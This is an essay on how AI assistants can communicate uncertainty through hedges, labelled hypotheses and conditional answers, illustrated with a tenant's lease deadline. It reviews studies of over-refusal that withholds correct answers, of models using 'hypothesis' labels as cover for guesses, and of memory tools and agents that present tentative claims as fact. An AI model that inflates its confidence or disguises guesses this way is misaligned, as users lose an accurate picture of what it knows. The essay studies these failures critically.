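Hedging is useful when the evidence favours one specific answer without settling the question. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models should hedge more because refusing withholds so many correct answers. They simulated a model that got 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence scores were well calibrated but, as is typical of current methods, only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. To cut its error rate to 5% by refusing, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

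If the model hedged instead, users would still see those correct answers. Yona and colleagues also suggest that a suitably hedged error should count as a hypothesis, not a hallucination. This is too generous, because a hedged claim is still an assertion. Hedged errors should still count as wrong claims, even if they do less harm than confident ones.

Hedging helps only if the hedges appear on the right claims. Yona and colleagues want each hedge to reflect the model's uncertainty about that answer. The model should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" when it might give a conflicting one. They consider this goal achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state. A model that met it would still make what they call "honest mistakes", where it is confident but wrong.

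Current models don't use hedging phrases consistently enough to meet this goal. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many didn't contradict the sentence. For each hedging phrase, they then averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it.

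This approach allows a model to have its own vocabulary. If it always used "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, a reader could learn to interpret the word that way. This works only if the meaning of each phrase stays the same, and meanings often changed between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's average confidence for each phrase on one set of questions to predict its confidence on new questions from the same set, the average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On different sets, the error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence also varied little from one phrase to another, which makes a small error easier to achieve.

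Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, a reader can learn much more from whether a sentence has a hedge than from whether the hedge is "likely" or "possibly".

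A claim can match the model's internal confidence perfectly and still rest on poor evidence. An assistant that always treats the tenant's email as reliable should still hedge the deadline, no matter how consistent its answers are.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes 2025 research by Jackson and colleagues, which found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, even though people in those situations may need the explanation most.

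### What readers understand by "likely"

Even if a model uses a word consistently, its readers may understand the word differently. One solution is to choose words by how people usually interpret them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this using a 2022 review by Vogel and colleagues, which gives the average probability that people attach to 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

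*MetaFaith* (2025) puts a similar list into the model's instructions, with a number for each phrase. Some of its values, rounded to whole percentages, are:

| Phrase | Value in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% |
| Highly likely | 87% |
| Likely | 71% |
| Probably | 69% |
| Better than even | 58% |
| Unlikely | 21% |

A model that follows this list will at least use the same word for the same level of confidence. But "likely" and "probably" are only two points apart, and readers can't be expected to notice the difference. A few clearly different phrases would probably work better than a long list.

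Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of readers take "likely" to mean 55% and half take it to mean 87%, the average is 71%, although nobody reads it that way. When a decision depends on the difference, the assistant should give a number or, better, describe the evidence. "One informal email gives this date" gives the tenant more information than "likely", and she may know whether the sender is reliable.

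Stating confidence as a number also has problems. Jiang and colleagues point out that "an 80% chance" might describe the model's confidence rather than how often such answers are right. Models have also tended to state very high percentages. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, which *Consistent but Miscalibrated* summarises, stated confidence averaged 94%, whatever the quality of the model's explanation. Those models are now old, but the result shows why developers should check stated percentages against actual accuracy before showing them to users.

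### Blanket caveats

A model can add the same warning to everything instead of identifying which claims are uncertain. Yona and colleagues point out that this uniform hedging gives users no information about individual answers. For example, "This may contain errors, so please check with a lawyer" applies equally to every sentence in a reply about the lease. It doesn't show the tenant that the notice period comes from the lease itself while the start date comes from an email.

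A hedge is more useful when it's attached to the doubtful claim. For example, an AI system could tell a tenant, "Your lease runs for five years and requires six months' notice. It probably began on 1 April 2024, but the only source for that date is an informal email." The tenant then knows to look for a document that confirms the start date.

Any conclusion that depends on the claim should also be hedged. Suppose the tenant's deadline depends on three details, and the assistant is 95% sure that it has read the length of the term correctly, 95% sure of the notice period and 70% sure of the start date. If these are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 63%. If the assistant hedges only the start date, the tenant may rely on the deadline without knowing that it is uncertain.

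The assistant can also combine both kinds of downgrading by saying, "The deadline falls between 30 June 2028 and 30 June 2029, and is probably 30 September 2028." The tenant can use the range if she must not be late, and the likely date if she only wants a rough plan.

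## Offering a labelled hypothesis

When the tenant wants an exact date, an assistant can offer one as a labelled hypothesis, without vouching for it. A complete labelled hypothesis has five parts: a mark that it is a conjecture, a specific claim, the basis for the claim, its rivals (other possibilities the evidence leaves open) and an observation that would settle the question. The middle column of the table, read from top to bottom, is a full reply to the tenant. The right-hand column breaks down a weaker reply, "Notice is due by 30 September 2028 (start date tbc)."

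| Part | Full hypothesis | Weakly labelled version |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | "This is an untested hypothesis, not a finding." | "(start date tbc)" |
| Claim | "Your last day for notice is 30 September 2028." | "Notice is due by 30 September 2028" |
| Basis | "One informal email gives 1 April 2024 as the start date." | None |
| Rivals | "The email may mean the day you got the keys. If the term began on 1 January, your last day is 30 June 2028." | None |
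| Deciding observation | "The start date in the signed lease will settle it. Please check it before you rely on this." | None |

The weak label comes after the claim, in brackets and abbreviated. It applies to the start date, so the tenant has to work out for herself that the deadline depends on that date. If she misses the label, the answer looks unqualified. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a hedge works by overriding this signal. His theory explains what a hedge does for a reader who takes it in, but only tests with real users can show how many readers do.

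The rival hypotheses are useful because they show how the hypothesis could be wrong even if its basis is sound. The email may be accurate about the keys and still give the wrong deadline. The January start also shows that the tenant could miss the deadline by three months if she trusts the guess.

### How conjecturing differs from asserting

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert something only if they know it. He writes that to assert is "to confer a responsibility (on oneself) for the truth of its content". Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, support this view with evidence from ordinary speech. "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds absurd. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, and becomes odd only if the speaker instead says they do know. This suggests that a plain statement presents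 the speaker as knowing it is true, and that a hedge removes that implication and some of the speaker's responsibility for the statement's truth.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) disagree in *Assertion Is Weak*. They think the basic rule is to say what you believe, and that belief requires only fairly modest confidence. Even if they are right, the tenant is better off with a label showing that the date rests on one email.

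Simion (2022) argues in *The epistemic normativity of conjecture* that conjecture has its own rule. The speaker must know that she has some good reason to believe the claim, but not enough to believe it outright. A doctor's conjecture that a patient has flu is faulty if she adds that she has no reason to think so. It is also faulty if she adds that she has conclusive evidence, because her listeners will have inferred that she doesn't know. An assistant would make the second mistake if it called the six-month notice period a hypothesis, since the lease states it.

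Most philosophers think conjecture demands little of the speaker. Simion accepts that it needs less evidence than assertion does, but argues that it demands more access to one's grounds. On her account, to conjecture that the term began on 1 April is in effect to assert that there is some reason, though not sufficient reason, to believe it. If assertion requires knowledge, the speaker must know that she has this reason. She therefore can't properly conjecture without access to her grounds, even though she can know a fact without remembering where she learned it. By this standard, a model that produces a plausible date but can't identify any grounds for it isn't in a position to conjecture.

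Here, a labelled hypothesis must have a basis, so it corresponds to what Simion calls a "conjecture". She uses "tabling a hypothesis" for putting an idea forward just to see what follows from it, which may need no evidence.

Hedged claims are harder to classify. Some theories sort speech acts by how well placed the speaker claims to be, and on those theories "Jane probably left" is not an assertion. Benton and van Elswyk leave the question open, because some evidence points the other way. If somebody asks who left and hears "Jane probably left", it makes sense to reply "That's false. Only Jack left." The person replying takes the claim to be that Jane left. "Notice is probably due by 30 September" can be corrected in the same way, which is a good reason to count it as a claim when measuring errors.

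### Can a chatbot assert anything?

All these accounts assume a speaker who can know things and take responsibility for them. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the arguments over whether a chatbot is such a speaker.

The case in favour starts with the fact that developers tune chatbots to give true and informative answers, so informing people is arguably part of their function. Chatbots also switch between answering, asking questions and telling stories, and people object to a falsehood in an answer but not in a story. When a user challenges a statement, a chatbot can defend it, explain it or take it back, much as a human speaker would.

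Critics reply that a chatbot may not understand its own words, may have no beliefs or intentions, and may be unable to track what its listener thinks. Butlin and Viebahn add that a speaker must have something to lose when people stop trusting it. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report errors. Few people would say that this thermometer asserts the temperature, even though it responds to criticism. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, also sceptical, describe language models as systems that track how words occur together, not whether statements are true.

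That description is too strong, given one of the experiments that Williams and Bayne cite. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. This is evidence that something in the models tracks truth, but it falls well short of showing that they have beliefs.

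Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and only in part. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. They reject the view that a chatbot merely speaks for somebody else, because in most conversations there is no obvious person or company whose assertion it would be. They also reject the view that users are only playing make-believe, because it leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

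The label is useful whether or not a chatbot can make assertions and bear responsibility for them. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge changes what attitude a hearer may reasonably form and also reduces the speaker's responsibility. If a chatbot can't bear responsibility, the hedge can't reduce it, but the tenant still has a reason to check the date before believing it, and she can do so by opening the email and the lease. Giving the basis for a hypothesis and a way to test it arguably matters more with a chatbot than with a human expert, because she can't rely on the chatbot having a reputation to protect.

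### How US intelligence analysts separate evidence from judgment

Intelligence analysts also have to offer conclusions that their sources don't settle. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, addresses this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended). The directive requires analysts to distinguish clearly between underlying information and their own assumptions and judgments.

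| Kind of statement | Meaning in the directive | Example from the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying information | Intelligence information used in the analysis | "An informal email gives 1 April 2024." |
| Assumption | A supposition used to frame or support an argument | "The email means the start of the term, not the day the tenant got the keys." |
| Judgment | A conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions | "The deadline is likely to be 30 September 2028." |

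Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change the judgment. They should also assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely outcome would do great harm. Together, these rules call for almost every part of the full reply to the tenant.

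The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which the word "probably" conflates. Likelihood concerns the event itself, and analysts must express it in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. Confidence concerns the basis for the judgment, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An assistant that followed this rule might write, "The term is likely to have begun on 1 April. I have low confidence in that estimate, because it rests on one email."

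ODNI also tells analysts to present every judgment that would be useful, and says they "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". The directive sets requirements, but it isn't evidence that analysts meet them or that their readers make better decisions as a result. It does provide for annual training and regular reviews of finished reports, and a developer could similarly review samples of an assistant's hypotheses.

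### Losing the label when the text is reused

A label on an answer is of little use if it disappears when another program summarises or stores the answer. Many AI agents keep a memory of past conversations and compress it to save space. Qualifying words are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them.

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether the form of a label affects whether it is kept when a model compresses the text. Kwon wrote two versions of 60 claims, with the same content and the same qualification. One version put the qualification in a bracketed aside, such as "(unconfirmed)", and the other put it in a labelled field, such as "CERTAINTY: unverified". Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compressed each claim together with seven other notes, into a total of either 25 or 12 words. A model that saw only the compressed text judged whether the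 claim was stored as fact, stored with its qualification or missing.

Both models kept the qualification more often with the field, at 30.3% versus 14.4% for Haiku and 56.1% versus 40.8% for Sonnet. The table shows what happened to the claims when Haiku had 25 words.

| Form of the label | Kept with its qualification | Stored as plain fact | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled field | 44% | 11% | 45% |
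| Bracketed aside | 21% | 28% | 52% |

A dropped hypothesis is less dangerous for the tenant than one stored as fact, and the field cut the share of hypotheses stored as fact by more than half. Making the aside longer didn't help. A repeat of the Haiku test, with the prediction set in advance, gave nearly the same advantage, 15.6 percentage points.

The compression was extreme, and even the field usually lost its qualification in the Haiku tests. Claude models did all the main judging, although 50 labels assigned by hand were consistent with their results. An earlier version with only ten claims found no reliable difference. The field helped least when a claim's sources disagreed. Sonnet's benefit on these claims was close to zero, though there were only seven of them. Kwon thinks a single field compresses two sources back into one clause. A developer could try giving each rival source its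 own field, which he did not test.

Commercial memory software can go beyond losing a label and turn a tentative remark into a confident statement of fact. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that two products that rewrite what they store, mem0 and LangMem, did this in every trial, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Agents that later read the stored text responded to how confident it sounded, not to the source it named. An assistant whose memory contains "The term began on 1 April 2024" will therefore have no reason to mention the email.

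A hypothesis can also be treated as better supported than it is when one program passes it to another. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a second model as an expert tool. The tool returns a diagnosis of pneumonia, which is only a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65. The agent records it as an observation and then treats it as justified to assert, without any new evidence about the patient. The example analyses how such systems are built and does not measure how often this happens.

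Tidy formatting can add to the problem because, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out, a value in a structured data field looks as if somebody has validated it. The danger comes from giving the claim a field and leaving out its status, so this is compatible with Kwon's advice to use fields. When the researchers passed an uncertainty signal along with the output, the receiving models were less overconfident.

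The label's wording may also affect whether it survives when the text is shortened. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) studied Japanese YouTube videos and found that compressing the transcripts mainly reduced conversational hedges, with no similar loss of formal ones. The study compared overall rates rather than tracking individual hedges, so it is only weak evidence that "unconfirmed" will survive compression better than "I guess".

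### Do models apply the label correctly?

To label a claim correctly, a model has to notice that its evidence falls short, even when the claim seems right to it. *Assertion and Belief* gives some reason to doubt that models will do this. The researchers described speakers in different situations and asked 12 models what each speaker could say. When a speaker's evidence showed that something was true but she believed it was false, the models allowed her to assert only that it was false. A model that applied this rule to itself would label claims it doubted but miss those it believed without enough evidence.

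The same models did distinguish between asserting something and reading the same words aloud. Few accepted "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" as a sincere statement. When the speaker was a pupil reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. But the models were judging an imaginary speaker, so these results don't show how well models label their own guesses.

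A system can make labels easier to check by recording what happens to each hypothesis. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol under which a research agent logs every hypothesis with its initial probability, its tests, the evidence and the verdict. The agent's initial probabilities were around 0.35 for entirely new ideas and 0.81 for those that merged earlier hypotheses. In three research tasks, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 was eventually supported. This is encouraging, but the agent updated its own beliefs, so it could have favoured ideas it already rated highly. Outside checks on the verdicts would make the record much stronger evidence.

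The tenant's assistant could keep a similar log. Once she finds the signed lease, the assistant should replace "untested" with what the lease shows and correct every stored copy of the deadline.

### When the label becomes a licence to guess

The main abuse of this response is to label any guess an "untested hypothesis" to escape blame for errors. Counting cautious words won't detect this. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) observes that earlier research on hedging did not distinguish hedges that express real doubt from those that only perform hesitancy.

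The usual reply is that a hypothesis must still come with a basis and a way to test it. A guess that a tenant's term began on 1 November fails this requirement if no reason is given for it, as does a doctor's unexplained conjecture that a patient has flu.

A labelled hypothesis works only if somebody checks the basis given for it. A model that can invent a date can also invent a reason for it, such as "Most leases in this area start in November", so the reason needs grounding like any other flat assertion. The suggested test must also be one that the user can carry out and that could count against the hypothesis. "Your landlord may be able to confirm this" is too vague because it doesn't tell the user what to ask the landlord for.

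An assistant could also offer so many hypotheses that one is bound to be right. If it listed the first day of every month in 2024, it could later claim to have named the correct date. Simion would prevent this by requiring clearly more support for a conjecture than against it, since at most one of several incompatible claims can be more likely than not.

Simion's rule may be too strict for an assistant, as one of her own examples suggests. A detective has seven suspects and gives the butler a 40% chance of being guilty and each of the victim's six sons 10%. Simion says the detective has only a practical reason to name the butler, because he is more likely innocent than guilty. But users often need a hypothesis for a practical reason, to decide what to check first. The detective can reasonably start with the butler, provided she also says he probably didn't do it.

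## Answering under a stated condition

An assistant that isn't prepared to assert any start date can still tell the tenant what would follow from one. It could say, "If the term began on 1 April 2024, notice is due by 30 September 2028." It would then be claiming only that the deadline follows from the start date, which the terms of her lease support.

The link between a condition and the answer can be wrong even when the condition is true. Suppose the assistant misreads the notice period as three months and writes, "If the term began on 1 April 2024, notice is due by 31 December 2028." The tenant checks the signed lease, sees 1 April and concludes that she has until the end of December. Her real deadline is three months earlier, and checking the date has made her more confident in the wrong answer. The assistant should state the condition and give the source of the link, so that she can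 check both, though Romanchuk's draft rules don't require this.

The misread answer is still wrong if the term began in January. Introductory logic treats an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false. A grader who did the same would excuse the misreading for every start date except 1 April, and a system could get a perfect score by choosing conditions that never hold. Graders should check whether the conclusion follows from the condition, whether or not the condition is true.

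### Building the answer

The assistant can build a conditional answer in five steps:

1. Find the unknown on which the answer turns. Here it is the start date, because the lease gives everything else.
2. Try other plausible values, as Bronder does, and drop the condition if the answer never changes. Here it does change, so the condition has to stay.
3. Put the condition before the conclusion. Some readers will ignore it anyway, but nobody should meet a bare date first.
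4. Decide how many branches to give. One is enough if the user has supplied the value herself or the evidence clearly favours it. If the evidence is split, she needs several.
5. Say how the user can find out which branch applies.

The system might tell the tenant, "If the term began on 1 January 2024, your last day for notice is 30 June 2028. If it began on 1 April, your last day is 30 September 2028. Both dates use the six months' notice in your lease. The signed copy should show the start date."

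### Two unknowns and four branches

Suppose the papers also include a letter in which the landlord offers to cut the notice period to three months, and the assistant can't tell whether the tenant accepted. With two possible start dates and two possible notice periods, the conditional answer has four branches.

| | Six months' notice | Three months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Term began on 1 January 2024 | 30 June 2028 | 30 September 2028 |
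| Term began on 1 April 2024 | 30 September 2028 | 31 December 2028 |

Two of the branches share a deadline, so the reply can be shorter: "If the term began on 1 January and you didn't accept the offer, your last day is 30 June 2028. If it began on 1 April and you did accept, it's 31 December 2028. In the other two cases, it's 30 September 2028." The assistant should add that she can find the start date in the signed lease, and that her reply to the landlord will show which notice period applies.

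A paragraph can hold about four branches, though this is a rule of thumb, not a measured limit. If it's also unclear whether notice counts from the day she posts it or the day it arrives, the answer needs eight branches with three conditions each, which is plainly too many for someone who wants to know when to write a letter. Every further yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of branches.

If the term could have started on any of the 366 days in 2024, a rule is easier to read than a list of dates: "The term ends the day before the fifth anniversary of its start, and notice is due six months before that." The same approach works for the *AbstentionBench* question about a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, where "Give 5 mg for each kilogram the dog weighs" covers every possible weight.

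### When to ask a question instead

The assistant could also ask the user to fill the gap. This is usually better than a conditional answer when only one unknown matters and the user is present and knows the answer. A tenant with two leases can easily say she means the one for the flat, and the assistant can then give her one date instead of two. But she probably can't say when her term began, because she hoped the papers would show that. Asking her would delay the answer without improving it, so the assistant should give her the conditional answer and point her to the signed lease.

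The assistant must also be able to list the possibilities before it can write a branch for each. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguous questions that have a few concrete readings from those that permit only a general request for more detail. For example, an assistant asked "What's the weather like?" can't write a branch for every town. *AM-Bench* (2026) draws a similar line for AI agents, between instructions that allow several readings and instructions that leave out a detail. Conditional answers suit the first kind better than the second.

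When an agent works unattended, a question may sit unread for hours. The agent can still do any work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as drafting the tenant's notice letter, and leave the question for her until she returns. It shouldn't send the letter based on an assumed answer, because she may not be able to take it back.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of agents that manage computer systems, found that models differ widely in how often they ask the user a question. Claude Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs with one software framework and 44.5% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% and went ahead with an action in 83.0%. Agents that stopped either asked a question or failed silently, without doing the task or asking about it, and almost never refused openly.

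Some systems ask for missing information only after they hit an obstacle. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks the user a targeted question after a tool call fails for lack of information. This avoids needless interruptions, but the agent won't ask if the tool call succeeds. For example, a calendar will accept an entry giving 30 September 2028 as the last day for notice, even if the agent guessed the date.

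Telling a model to ask when something is unclear doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. Without such a prompt, models rarely ask clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing*, which tested models from 2025 and earlier, found them in at most about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions.

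### An experiment with research agents

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, come closest to comparing questions with stated assumptions. They studied deep research agents, which run a series of searches and write a long report. To learn what people leave out, they collected 176 cases in which three junior researchers had to add information to a query before they got a satisfactory report. In 45% of cases the first query lacked scope, such as a period or place. It lacked a technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%.

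The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks. The table shows how three agents responded to questions from one of them, ResearchQA, with all those details removed.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and answered | Answered without noting the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
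| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Scores on these questions were 60% to 65% lower than on the full versions. Wen and colleagues could check the citations of two agents, and the cited sources supported the claims in those agents' reports about as often as before. The agents had answered questions the user hadn't asked, but their answers were still well grounded.

Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. For three of the four types of stripped query, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that ignored the gap. This is weak evidence against stating assumptions, because the agents chose which gaps to flag. The researchers suggest that the agents may have noticed the serious gaps and passed over those that were easy to fill. The scoring also compared each report with the full original question, so an agent got no credit for warning the reader that it might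 have misunderstood.

One case shows the limits of branching. The original question was about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey. When the researchers replaced the name with "a fungus", DR Tulu discussed two possible interpretations, but neither focused on that species, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. It would have been better to ask which fungus the user meant.

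The study doesn't measure how much the user's reply to such a question would have improved the report. The design used in *LHAW* (2026) could measure this. It removes details from long tasks, gives agents a tool that answers their questions using the original instructions, and calculates the improvement per question asked. Adding a group of agents that must state their assumptions instead of asking questions would allow a direct comparison of the two approaches.

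### Datasets of questions with more than one answer

Researchers first approached ambiguous questions by trying to find every answer. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, found that more than half the questions in an existing benchmark were ambiguous. They built a dataset of 14,042 questions for which a system must find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. Each rewritten question serves as a condition under which its answer applies. Later datasets added clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) pairs each of 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for the user. *PRACTIQ* (2025), which covers database queries, includes clarifying questions for some ambiguous requests and results that allow for several interpretations for others.

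In *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), answers include the conditions under which they apply. UK residents who had seen only an outline of a government policy page described a situation and asked a question about it. Other workers then read the whole page and recorded each answer with its conditions. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she wants to know whether she can get help with the funeral costs. The answer is yes if she is arranging a funeral in the UK. The page also requires a close relationship with the dead person, but the answer omits this condition because Ann has already said that he was her husband. A good conditional answer likewise includes only the conditions that the user's information leaves unsettled.

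Of the 3,427 questions, 803 had conditional answers. To score full marks, a system had to give every correct answer and identify exactly the parts of the page that contained the unmet conditions. On the conditional questions, the best system scored 45.2 out of 100 for answers alone and 4.7 for answers and conditions together. People scored 74.7 and 48.3, which suggests that the task was strict as well as hard. Over the whole dataset, the systems scored best when they never gave conditions. Most questions had none, so the systems lost more marks for unnecessary conditions than they gained for necessary ones.

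These systems predate today's chatbots. In *KGCaRe*, Verma, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract facts from the policy pages, including rules of the form "if consent is not given, permission must come from the court". They then gave the answering model both the facts and relevant passages. This beat the existing methods they tried on the same questions, although the newest of their four models was GPT-4o.

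*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models answer better when they first work out the conditions an answer depends on. One example is the question of when the US left the gold standard. The answer is 1933 if leaving means suspending conversion into gold at home, 1968 if it means dropping the legal requirement for gold reserves, and 1971 if it means ending conversion for other countries. For 2,000 such questions, models received passages from Wikipedia and had to state the conditions, answer under each one and cite their sources. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

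| Model | No conditions | Conditions found by the model | Reference conditions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GLM4-Plus | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

All eight models improved when they identified conditions first, and improved again when Li and colleagues supplied the reference conditions, though GPT-4o gained almost nothing from that last step. GPT-4o's lead may partly reflect the fact that it drafted the reference answers, which people then checked and corrected. Some of the improvement in the second column may also come from covering more of the expected answers, not from getting any one of them right more often.

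The models also had trouble choosing the number of branches. The reference answers average about two per question. GPT-4o gave slightly fewer, while GLM4-Plus gave about three, so a GLM4-Plus user would often have had to rule out an extra branch.

### Missing context in HealthBench

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations, tests handling missing context as a separate skill. According to *Medmarks* (2026), one of HealthBench's seven themes is context-seeking, in which a model must notice that key information is missing and ask for the most informative details. Another is responding under uncertainty, in which it must hedge appropriately when information is incomplete or medical knowledge is unsettled. Graders can also mark replies for context awareness, which includes asking for clarification when needed.

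These descriptions cover questions and hedges but don't mention conditional answers. This gap matters because a conditional answer can be safer than a question when time is short. If a parent describes a child's allergic reaction without mentioning her breathing, the assistant shouldn't wait for a reply. "If she is struggling to breathe, call an ambulance now" is useful even if the parent never writes back, and the assistant can ask its questions afterwards. HealthBench does have a separate set of 3,671 examples whose criteria, validated by several doctors, cover critical behaviour such as emergency referrals.

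### How conditional answers fail

The most common failure is probably not stating the assumption. In the study of research agents, this could happen before the agents began writing. When a query lacked its scope, a larger share of the agents' search terms came from neither the user nor anything they had read, which suggests that they were filling the gap from training. One question was about a drug that controls bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question left out the surgery, the report turned towards bleeding in the lungs. Checking the citations won't expose such an assumption, because the agent has found sources that fit it. Wen and colleagues suggest monitoring the search terms for signs of missing information.

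Models may also overlook the details that people omit most. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, models explaining why a question was ambiguous cited shared names more often than people did and cited unstated scope less often.

A stated condition is of little use if the user can't check it. A tenant who is told that notice is due by 30 September 2028 "if a court would treat the email as binding" won't get a ruling in time. She could check a condition such as "if the signed lease says 1 April" by reading the lease. When there is no condition she can check, telling her the earliest possible deadline will help her more.

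An assistant can also choose a condition that it knows to be false. Suppose the lease requires six months' notice and nobody has offered to change it. "If your notice period is three months, you have until 31 December" may be a valid inference, but it could lead her to rely on a deadline that her papers rule out. If she wants that date because she plans to negotiate, the assistant should say that the lease requires six months and use wording such as "if the period were three months, the deadline would be 31 December".

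Other conditions are too broad to be informative. "If all the relevant terms apply as expected, notice is due by 30 September" can hardly be wrong, since any other deadline would mean that some term had not applied as expected. Vague conditions cause a similar problem. For the question about the gold standard, a small model called Gemma2 generated the condition "abandonment of the gold standard in the early 20th century". The reader can't use this to choose between the dates without knowing which event counts as leaving.

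Finally, an agent can state a condition correctly but fail to record it. It might work out the deadline for a lease starting on 1 April, enter 30 September in the tenant's calendar and, a week later, book a removal van to match. The calendar entry doesn't show that the date was conditional. The agent should store the condition with the result, preferably in a labelled field like those Kwon tested. Anything calculated from the result needs the same condition, and a plan that combines two conditional results needs both conditions. If the signed lease gives a start date of 1 January, the agent has to change the van booking as well as the calendar.

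## Choosing between refusal and an answer with stated assumptions

A conditional answer helps the tenant only if she finds out whether the condition holds. If she reads "If the term began on 1 April 2024, notice is due by 30 September 2028" and writes 30 September in her diary without checking when the term began, she is no better off than if the assistant had left out the condition. Whether the assistant should refuse instead depends on how likely the date is to be right, how much a wrong date would harm her and how likely she is to check.

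### When a flat answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs her *c*, and a refusal is worth 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, a flat answer is worth, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

The expected value of answering is above zero only if *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, *c* is 1 and the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, it needs to be more than 90% sure.

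The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Researchers usually state Chow's rule with a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection. In the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the best system rejects a case if its top choice has a probability of at most 1 − *d*.

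The two rules are the same. Compared with a right answer, a refusal loses 1 and a wrong answer loses 1 + *c*, so *d* is 1/(1 + *c*) and the threshold 1 − *d* is *c*/(1 + *c*). A system can apply the rule without knowing the exact probability that its answer is right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *d* is 0.2, the system only has to know whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

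Designers can also choose a confidence threshold *t* first and set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes answering worthwhile only above that threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes stating both numbers in a test's instructions so that the model can take the scoring into account. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. The paper lists 2 instead of 3 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from about 67%.

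Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that train a model with one fixed penalty, because they build in the same attitude to risk for everybody. An assistant helping one person has an advantage, because the tenant can tell it how much missing the deadline would harm her.

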